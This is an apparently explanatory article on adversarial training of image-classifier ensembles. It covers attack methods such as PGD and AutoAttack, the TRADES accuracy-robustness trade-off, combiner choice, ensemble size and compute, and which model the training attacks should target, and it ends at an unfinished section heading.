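# Adversarial training of model ensembles: choices that trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy

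## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and how an ensemble is trained against attack

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. An attacker can change a picture of a dog so slightly that no person would notice, but the network classifies it as a cat, often with high confidence. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, one of the most reliable defences so far, generates such pictures during training and fits the network to them, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called base models, whose outputs a fixed rule (the combiner) turns into one prediction. Building an ensemble involves more decisions than training a single network, and most of them affect accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial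 pictures.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack with a stated perturbation budget, ε, which limits how much the attacker may change each input. In image experiments, ε is usually 8/255, meaning that each pixel's red, green and blue intensities, which run from 0 to 255, may each rise or fall by at most 8. In papers that rescale intensities to between 0 and 1, the same budget appears as 0.031. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an input unchanged.

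Most of the experiments use two small collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as ships and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report that a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reached 93.81% clean accuracy but misclassified every test image under a ten-step attack with budget 0.031.

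### How an attack works

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's loss (its numerical error) changes when each pixel value changes slightly. A black-box attacker either sees only the model's outputs or builds a substitute model and attacks that, hoping the same altered picture will also fool the real target, which is called transfer. Against an ensemble, a white-box attacker has all the base models and the combiner.

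The simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

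where x is the picture, y its true label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and α the step size. The projection Π pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Take one red value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient there is positive, more red means a higher loss, so PGD raises the value to 122; the size of the gradient plays no part, only its sign. The other 3,071 values in the picture move at the same moment. Four steps in the same direction bring the red value to 128, and from then on Π cancels any further rise. Typical tests use 10 or 20 steps, often from a random starting point inside the budget.

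Whether PGD comes close to finding the worst possible change has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting altered images were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much worse change, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

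Testing with PGD alone can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its predictions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD failed until they divided the scores by a constant. This is a case of gradient masking, where uninformative gradients hide adversarial examples that exist.

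Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

- A version of PGD that starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then resumes from the best picture so far.
- The same procedure with a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
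- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, a black-box search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

A picture counts as robustly classified only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, it was more than ten points lower. They offer the set as a minimum test. The choice of attack also affects the robust accuracy measured for ensembles. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, report an ensemble of eight small networks with 46.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD and 40.36% under AutoAttack, at the same budget of 8/255.

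Both figures are upper bounds, because a better attack might succeed on pictures where the one used failed. Computing a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, which makes it infeasible in practice for large networks. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the name of the attack used to measure it.

### The training objective, for one model and for several

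Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here δ is the change to the picture, and the condition under "max" keeps the change to each pixel within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry and colleagues alternate between the two. For each batch of images, they run PGD against the current network, replace the images with the results, and update the parameters as usual. Each update changes the network slightly, so they run the attack afresh for the next batch. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% against transferred examples.

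The many gradient steps typically make adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Training with a one-step attack is much faster, but it can lead to what *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD can collapse to nearly 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Meanwhile, accuracy against the one-step attack used in training climbs, sometimes above clean accuracy, so testing only against that attack would miss the failure.

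An ensemble has several sets of parameters to fit and some relations between them to control. Deng and Mu write the loss that most ensemble defences share, for one input x with label y and N base models h¹ to hᴺ, as

$$L_E(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\left(h^i(x), y\right) + \omega\,\mathrm{Reg}\left(h(x)\right) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Diversity}\left(h^1(x),\dots,h^N(x),y\right)$$

The sum trains each base model to classify the input correctly by itself. The regularisation term acts on the combined output h(x); some methods use the entropy of h(x), which measures how evenly the ensemble spreads its probability over the classes. The diversity term compares the base models with one another, usually to keep them from failing on the same inputs. The builder chooses the weights ω and γ before training.

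The weight γ on the diversity penalty can strongly affect what training favors. Suppose two base models assign the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.105 and 0.511, which sum to 0.616. If the diversity penalty on this input is 0.4, then γ = 0.5 adds 0.2, about a quarter of the total loss. With γ = 5, the penalty adds 2.0, more than three times the classification loss, so training will make the models less alike even if their predictions get worse.

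The formula also does not specify whether x is a clean or an adversarial image, which model the attack targeted if x is adversarial, or whether every base model has to train on x. Two ensembles with the same loss formula can therefore differ in all of these.

### TRADES: one penalty and one weight

The effect of a weight is clearest with a single model and a single penalty. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a piece of bookkeeping. A model fails on an input under attack either because it was wrong already, or because it was right but the input lies within the budget of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. So

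robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is one minus clean accuracy. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(f(x), y\right) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L\left(f(x), f(x')\right)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second compares the model's predictions on the clean picture and an altered one, x', which the attack chooses within its budget to make the two predictions differ as much as possible. Implementations commonly measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they become more different; *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses this form and calls the weight β. The second term does not include the label y, so it does not penalize a model that makes the same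 wrong prediction before and after the attack, and only the clean term corrects the error.

The weight on the divergence term can change which of two models has the lower training loss. Suppose there are two classes, and model A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture and 0.6 after the attack, while model B gives it 0.8 and 0.7. A then has a clean loss of 0.105 and a divergence of 0.226, and B has 0.223 and 0.026. The total loss is the clean loss plus the weight times the divergence. At a weight of 0.1, the total is 0.128 for A and 0.226 for B, so training favors A, which is more confident on clean pictures. At a weight of 5, the totals are 1.24 and 0.35, so training favors B. The two totals are equal at a weight of about 0.6.

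Zhang and colleagues measured the same thing on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, using a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD test:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

These pairs form a trade-off curve whose slope changes a lot. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.75 points and increases robust accuracy by 11.18 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points and increases robust accuracy by 0.39, which is hardly more than the variation between training runs. On MNIST, a far easier set of handwritten digits, raising the weight across the same range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

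A better method can also reach combinations of clean and robust accuracy that another method cannot. With a larger network, TRADES at weight 1 got 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, against 87.30% and 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues under a 20-step test. At weight 6 it got 84.92% and 56.61%. A new defence has to be compared with the old one's whole curve of clean against robust accuracy, because raising a weight can increase robust accuracy without any improvement in the method.

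### Why the two accuracies can conflict

Clean and robust accuracy necessarily conflict if classes lie closer together than the attacker can reach. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the inputs lie on a line divided into intervals of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the intervals makes no clean errors but fails on every point under attack. A classifier that always predicts the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy.

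*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a subtler example. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. It also has many weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by η, towards the label. Any one weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the average of them all is an excellent predictor. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, which gives more than 99% clean accuracy. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 2η, which moves the mean of the average to three standard deviations on the wrong side. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, whose value is +1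 or −1.

From this they prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on such data has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker whose budget is at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore cannot exceed 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% cannot exceed 76%. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% on both.

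The factor of 19 comes from pairs of inputs that the classifier cannot tell apart. If an input is labelled +1 and its strong feature is correct, an attacker can shift its weak features so that it looks exactly like a clean input labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it can be right about only one of them. Such attacked inputs occur with probability 0.95 and the matching clean inputs with probability 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. Each point of clean accuracy lost on the matching clean inputs can therefore add at most 19 points of accuracy under attack.

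Neither more training data nor an ensemble helps here, because the bound covers every classifier, including a group of base models with a combiner. The example also suggests why base models trained separately in the ordinary way tend to fail together. They all rely on the same weak features, so an adversarial example that shifts those features will transfer from one model to the next, as Tsipras and colleagues point out.

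Yang and colleagues replied that real image sets do not look like this. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, and every test image is at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. Both distances are about seven times the budget of 0.031. The results were similar for MNIST and two other image sets after they set aside a handful of duplicates and noisy images.

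They then proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy both on clean inputs and under any attack with budget r. This classifier chooses the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. An attacked picture has moved at most 0.031 from its own class and is still at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The theorem does not apply to the data of Tsipras and colleagues because the classes overlap, and because the paper's bound requires a budget as large as the gap between the class means.

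The reply rebuts the claim that the conflict is built into image classification, but it is much weaker as evidence of what training can achieve. The proof requires knowing the full extent of each class, which no finite training set reveals, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances between sampled images do not settle the distances between the underlying distributions. Their own networks still showed the trade-off. On the CIFAR-10 test images, adversarial training gave 83.51% clean accuracy, ten points below ordinary training, and 43.51% robust accuracy. On the training images, the same network had 99.84% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 50 points higher than on the test images.

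So the network can meet both goals on pictures it has seen but not on new ones. To fix this, Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With TRADES at weight 6, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and barely changed clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

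Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong during training. The common explanation is that networks don't learn the hardest adversarial examples well enough and end up with overly complex decision boundaries. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found nearly the reverse in an adversarially trained ResNet-18, where successful attacks changed the network's raw scores less than failed ones did. They argue that training pushes too hard for identical outputs on the images where attacks succeed and leaves the boundary in the wrong place.

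Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that a simplified transformer must lose clean accuracy to gain robustness when the data come from two classes that each follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, even with unlimited training data. The best clean classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. The best robust classifier first adds a constant to every variance. This constant grows with the attack budget, so features with small variance lose much of their extra influence.

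In an example with two features, both with mean 0.5 and with variances of 1 and 0.1, the clean classifier weights the second feature ten times as heavily as the first and is right 95.1% of the time. If an attacker can move the input a straight-line distance of 0.52, the robust classifier adds a constant of 1 to each variance, which lowers the ratio of the weights to 1.8. Clean accuracy drops to 88.9%, while robust accuracy rises from 53.4% to 61.3%. If the variances were equal, both classifiers would use the same ratio and robustness would not reduce clean accuracy, which is the exception in Kumano's theorem.

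## Choosing the number and size of base models and how to combine them

Anyone building an ensemble must decide how many networks to train, how large to make them and how to combine their outputs. The combination method is very easy to change, but a poor one can lose more robust accuracy than several extra base models add.

### Average or maximum

For each class, the average combiner takes the mean of the base models' probabilities, while the maximum combiner keeps only the highest one. For N base models and class j, Deng and Mu write the two rules as

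$$h_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^i_j(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_j(x) = \max_{i}\, h^i_j(x)$$

The ensemble then predicts the class with the highest combined value. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog and three base models respond like this:

| | Dog | Cat | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
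| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The average gives the right answer, but the maximum gives "cat" because model C assigns "cat" a higher probability than A or B assigns to the right answer. Adding ten copies of model A would not change the maximum. Under the average, a change in one model's output can shift the gap between two classes by at most 2/N, or 0.25 with eight models. If the average favors "dog" by more than that, an attacker cannot change the prediction by fooling only one model.

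Taking the maximum can also correct a prediction when one model is confidently right and the others are wrong with low confidence. On clean images, these corrections may roughly cancel out the errors that the maximum causes. They don't cancel out under attack, because the attacker looks for a change that makes some model confidently wrong and can use the whole perturbation budget on the weakest one.

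Deng and Mu's results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. They tested ensembles of eight ResNet-20 models (small 20-layer networks) with both combiners. Five of the six training methods (GAL, CLDL, ADP, DVERGE and TRS) discourage the base models from failing in the same way. The sixth, SoE, is designed to let the most confident base model decide the prediction for each input.

| Training method | Clean, average (%) | Clean, maximum (%) | AutoAttack, average (%) | AutoAttack, maximum (%) |
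|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 80.85 | 80.65 | 36.76 | 9.26 |
| CLDL | 84.15 | 83.69 | 37.04 | 15.30 |
| SoE | 82.19 | 82.36 | 32.68 | 18.37 |
| ADP | 82.14 | 80.08 | 35.53 | 27.72 |
| DVERGE | 85.12 | 84.89 | 39.20 | 35.15 |
| TRS | 83.15 | 82.67 | 9.10 | 7.66 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes except with ADP, where it falls by two points. Robust accuracy falls by 27.5 points with GAL, 21.7 with CLDL and 14 with SoE. It falls by only four with DVERGE, perhaps because DVERGE is designed to make several base models learn each example, which would leave fewer images on which an attack can cause a large error in a single model.

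Under 20-step PGD, a weaker test, combining models by the maximum lowers CLDL's accuracy only from 45.32% to 39.34%, a drop of about six points instead of 22. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that the gradient of a maximum passes only through the model that currently gives the highest value, so successive attack steps can target different models.

On CIFAR-100, CLDL's accuracy under AutoAttack drops from 15.52% to 4.51%. Clean accuracy falls by 4.3 points for ADP and 2.6 points for CLDL, which are larger losses than on CIFAR-10. With eight models and 100 classes, any of 792 wrong-class probabilities could be the maximum, compared with 72 when there are ten classes.

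Deng and Mu attribute the advantage of averaging to its statistical stability. More elaborate weighting may not add much. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) compared the plain average with a gating network, which sets the base models' weights separately for each input, and found that the two performed about equally well.

### More base models or larger ones

*AUTE* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures on the number and size of base models. It proposes a training method of the same name, but also reports the effects of number and size in ensembles trained with existing methods. These baselines include TRADES, MART, HAT, STAT and AROW. MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies even before the attack, and HAT uses an ordinarily trained helper network to handle heavily altered images. STAT trains on images altered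 to lower the loss, and AROW regularises most strongly on the images that are easiest to attack.

Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with a budget of 8/255:

| Method | Three ResNet-20 | Eight ResNet-20 | Three WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 76.6 / 48.7 | 78.0 / 50.7 | 84.4 / 56.0 |
| MART | 74.7 / 50.4 | 75.0 / 51.9 | 86.2 / 58.2 |
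| HAT | 77.2 / 49.2 | 79.2 / 50.7 | 86.3 / 57.3 |
| STAT | 76.3 / 50.3 | 77.0 / 51.3 | 86.2 / 59.1 |
| AROW | 76.2 / 51.3 | 77.4 / 52.7 | 85.8 / 59.2 |

(The paper doesn't label the last column as three models, but the gains it quotes for larger networks start from its three-model results.)

Going from three small models to eight raises both clean and robust accuracy for every method, by an average of 1.1 points clean and 1.5 points robust. Raising the weight in TRADES, by contrast, trades one accuracy for the other. Replacing the three small models with three large ones adds far more, an average of 9.6 points clean and 8.0 points robust.

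The large ones also take far more compute. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width as a multiple of a basic network's. The parameter count grows roughly with the depth and the square of the width. A WideResNet-34-10 has about 46 million parameters, judging by the sizes listed for similar networks in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). A ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million.

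Bartoldson and colleagues also counted the arithmetic in adversarial training. An ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes through the network: one to compute the output and the equivalent of two to compute the gradients. With TRADES and a ten-step attack, a training step costs 27. The attack takes 20 of these, a pass over the clean images takes one, and the loss and the update take six. For the whole of training they arrive at

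$$\text{operations} \approx 7822 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{images seen}$$

If each base model goes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images 100 times, it sees five million images, and the formula gives these rough costs:

| Ensemble | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-20 | 0.8 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Eight ResNet-20 | 2.2 million | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Three WideResNet-34-10 | 138 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

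Going from three small models to eight multiplies compute by 2.7, and switching to large models multiplies it by about 170. Either change adds roughly one point of robust accuracy per doubling of compute. Larger models add more clean accuracy, at 1.3 points per doubling compared with 0.8 for more models.

Those rates will eventually fall as the ensemble grows. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ between base models, but not mistakes they all make, so the hundredth ResNet-20 should add much less than the eighth. With TRADES, the gains in robust accuracy were already shrinking: going from three to five models added 1.2 points, and going from five to eight added 0.8. Huang and colleagues report no spread between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

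Parameter count is also a poor guide across different designs. Huang and colleagues tried VggNet-16, an older network with about 15 million parameters. With MART, it raised clean accuracy from 74.7% to 82.5% but left robust accuracy at 50.1%, slightly below that of the ensemble of three ResNet-20 models. Three ResNet-18 models, which have fewer parameters than VggNet-16, reached 55.8% robust accuracy with the same method.

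Practical limits may determine the number and size of base models anyway. Several small networks can train on separate machines if each is attacked on its own, whereas a large network needs more memory on each machine. But every base model must run whenever the ensemble classifies an image, so prediction with eight models takes eight times as much computation as with one.

A builder can also use extra base models to recover clean accuracy. Training against a smaller perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy less but gives less robustness, and combining several such models restores some of that robustness. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020), an ensemble of eight models trained at 44% of a single model's budget matched that model's robust accuracy and had 6.4% higher clean accuracy. Because the single model was not eight times as large, this result is only weak evidence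 about the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

### One large network at equal cost

Grefenstette and colleagues compared an ensemble of two WideResNet-28-10 models with a single network of the same depth but width 15, which has roughly as many parameters as the pair. The ensemble was more robust. They attribute this to training the pair together against attacks on the combined output, rather than simply to averaging two robust networks. The experiment used three random seeds and PGD attacks of up to 500 steps, but it predates AutoAttack.

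Results with smaller networks were less encouraging. In *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* (2018), one adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 75.11% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of two trained separately had 74.96%, and an ensemble of two trained jointly had 75.75%. Neither improved robust accuracy much. Pairing a ResNet-20 with a deeper ResNet-44 gave 77.92% clean accuracy. The paper's own two-model ensemble, which injects random noise into the networks, reached 80.34% and was more robust than a wide network with the same number of parameters. The noise seems to have mattered more in that ensemble than the second network.

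The work of Bartoldson and colleagues allows a rough estimate for larger networks. They fitted a formula for test loss to training runs with networks of 6 to 316 million parameters. The part that depends on the number of parameters, N, is

$$\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}$$

Tripling N from 46 million to 138 million lowers this term from 0.097 to 0.074. By their conversion from loss to accuracy, that is a gain of about 1.7 points under 40-step PGD. For comparison, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, lists a single WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES at 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues' three-model version has 2.9 points higher robust accuracy and half a point lower clean accuracy.

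On these figures, three networks beat one network of their combined size by about one percentage point in robust accuracy, but that margin is too small to rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to runs on millions of synthetic images, not on the 50,000 real ones, and the TRADES entry on the leaderboard used a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.031.

Better training can make a single network about as accurate as an ensemble with far more parameters. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that a WideResNet-28-10, with about 37 million parameters, reached 84.33% clean and 55.19% AutoAttack accuracy using a well-tuned version of TRADES and no extra data. A newer loss raised these to 84.50% and 55.79%, close to the three-model TRADES ensemble (84.4% and 56.0%), which has about four times as many parameters.

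The ensemble has only a small advantage over the best single networks. Among RobustBench's WideResNet-34-10 entries trained without added or synthetic images, the highest robust accuracy is 58.04%, with 85.32% clean accuracy. An ensemble of three such networks trained with AROW reaches 59.2% robust and 85.8% clean accuracy. That is a gain of about one point and half a point, respectively, but the ensemble has three times the parameters. Another single network on the list has 57.81% robust accuracy and 88.71% clean accuracy, which is higher than any of the three-model baselines.

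Ensembles of small models compare better with single models. Eight ResNet-20 models trained with TRADES have, in total, about a fifth as many parameters as one ResNet-18. The ensemble reaches 78.0% clean accuracy and 50.7% robust accuracy, close to the 80.24% and 51.06% of one ResNet-18 on the leaderboard. But a better-trained ResNet-18 reaches 85.71% and 52.48%.

### Why the leading single models are so far ahead

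In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was a single WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. That is nine and 18 points above the three-model TRADES ensemble. Most of the difference has nothing to do with ensembles. The table puts that ensemble beside single networks trained on different numbers of synthetic images, which image-generating models produce in the style of CIFAR-10:

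| Model | Synthetic images | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 84.59 | 55.54 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | none | 84.33 | 55.19 |
| Three WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | none | 84.4 | 56.0 |

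The WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images is eight points more accurate on clean images and 12 points more accurate under attack than the other WideResNet-28-10 in the table, though their training differed in other ways too. A single ResNet-18 trained with 10 million synthetic images comes within half a point of the ensemble's robust accuracy, with less than a tenth of its parameters. The use of synthetic images is easy to miss on the leaderboard, which lists these models as using no extra data and mentions the images only in notes.

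Computing power differs just as much. Training the leading model took 500 million images and more than 10²¹ operations, at least 180 times the estimate above for three WideResNet-34-10 models. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* observes that the best models on the leaderboard are often very large and trained by industrial laboratories with large computing budgets. Ensemble researchers have mostly worked with small networks and the original 50,000 images, so the 18-point gap doesn't measure the effect of using one network instead of several.

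Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its computing budget. They used the same budget to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has only 79 million parameters, on more images, and its robust accuracy was about a percentage point higher. When the synthetic images are good, they recommend increasing network size and the number of images at roughly the same rate. An ensemble builder with spare computing power may likewise gain more from additional training images than from another base model.

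The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy persists even at this scale. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of the leading model with one that classifies by distance to a typical example of each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang used a quarter of the test images and fewer attack steps than RobustBench, which raises the scores by about half a point. The new layer obscures gradients, so Wang had to attack it through substitute models. A stronger attack could lower the robust accuracy below 76.4%.

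## Choosing which model the training attacks are aimed at

When a single network trains on adversarial examples, the attack uses that network's own gradients. An ensemble has several sets of gradients, one for each base model and one for the combined output, and they produce different adversarial examples. The choice of gradients affects which weaknesses training removes.

### Three possible targets

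Let x̃ⁱ be a picture altered to raise the loss of base model hⁱ, and x̃ᴱ a picture altered to raise the loss of the combined output h. The loss for base model i can then take one of three forms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{separate attacks:}\quad & \ell\left(h^i(\tilde{x}^{i}), y\right)\\
\text{ensemble attacks:}\quad & \ell\left(h^i(\tilde{x}^{E}), y\right)\\
\text{cross-training:}\quad & \sum_{j\neq i}\ell\left(h^i(\tilde{x}^{j}), y\right)
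\end{aligned}$$

With separate attacks, each base model learns to withstand the input changes that harm it most. It may never train on changes that do moderate damage to all the models at once, which can be enough to fool their average. Ensemble attacks produce such changes, but they can miss a weakness in one model if the others make up for it. Cross-training teaches each model to resist attacks on the others, so an adversarial example for one is less likely to fool another. But no model trains on the examples made against itself, so its own weaknesses can remain.

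An attack on the ensemble and an attack on one of its base models can change the same pixel value in opposite directions. With the average combiner and cross-entropy loss, the ensemble's gradient is a weighted mean of the base models' gradients. Each model's weight is its share of the total probability that the models assign to the true class. Suppose model A gives the true class 0.8 and model B gives it 0.2, and the gradients of their losses at this pixel value are −1 and +3. The ensemble's gradient is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so an ensemble attack lowers the value. A separate attack on B would raise it, because that increases B's loss. Training on the ensemble attack therefore doesn't address B's weakness at this pixel value.

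Separate and ensemble attacks take about the same amount of compute. A ten-step attack on an eight-model ensemble runs all eight models at every step, while eight separate ten-step attacks run one model each. Both take 80 forward and backward passes per picture. Cross-training can reuse the eight altered pictures from separate attacks, but each model then trains on seven of them, so training takes 56 passes instead of eight.

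### One loss for the average or one for each model

When the attack targets the whole ensemble, the base models can also share a single loss on their average output, ℓ(h(x̃ᴱ), y), instead of each minimising its own. Grefenstette and colleagues trained their ensembles this way, giving clean and adversarial images equal weight. Their pair of large networks kept 52% accuracy under a 500-step PGD attack. Two networks trained separately, each on its own adversarial examples, and combined only for the test kept 47%, and a single network kept 44%. They attribute the five-point gap between the pairs to joint training, but the pairs differed in both the attack's target and the loss, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference helped.

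The shared loss also left some of the networks surprisingly weak on their own. In an ensemble of four with 87.6% clean accuracy, the individual networks' clean accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 79.1%. Under the strongest attack that Grefenstette and colleagues found for each, accuracy was between 23.7% and 43.9% for the individual networks and 49.7% for the ensemble.

A possible reason is that the shared loss multiplies each network's own loss gradient by that network's share of the total probability the networks give the true class. If two networks give the true class 0.9 and 0.1, the weaker one's gradient is multiplied by only 0.1, so the network that most needs correcting can get the smaller correction. With separate losses, neither gradient is scaled down in this way. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each network may be more confident on the pictures it handles well, so averaging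 would hide its failures on others, but they did not test this.

Sharing a loss lowers accuracy on clean images. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, trained ensembles of eight different network designs on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Separate losses gave higher accuracy every time, by about 4 to 14 points depending on the design. Five ResNet-18 models, for example, reached 68.10% with separate losses and 62.74% with a shared one.

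Their explanation starts from an identity. If diversity is the mean loss of the individual models minus the loss of the ensemble, then

ensemble loss = mean individual loss − diversity.

A shared loss therefore rewards diversity automatically, but the models can become more diverse without learning anything useful. Suppose two models each give the true class a probability of 0.6. The ensemble's loss and the mean individual loss are both 0.511. If one model moves to 0.9 and the other to 0.3, the average is still 0.6, so the ensemble's loss stays at 0.511, but the mean individual loss rises to 0.655. The difference of 0.144 counts as diversity even though the ensemble's prediction hasn't changed. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. The opposing shifts cancel on the training images but not reliably on new ones, so the gap between training and test performance widens.

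They did not study adversarial training, so their result does not contradict that of Grefenstette and colleagues. It does suggest keeping the ensemble attack and giving each base model its own loss.

### The baseline of Li and colleagues

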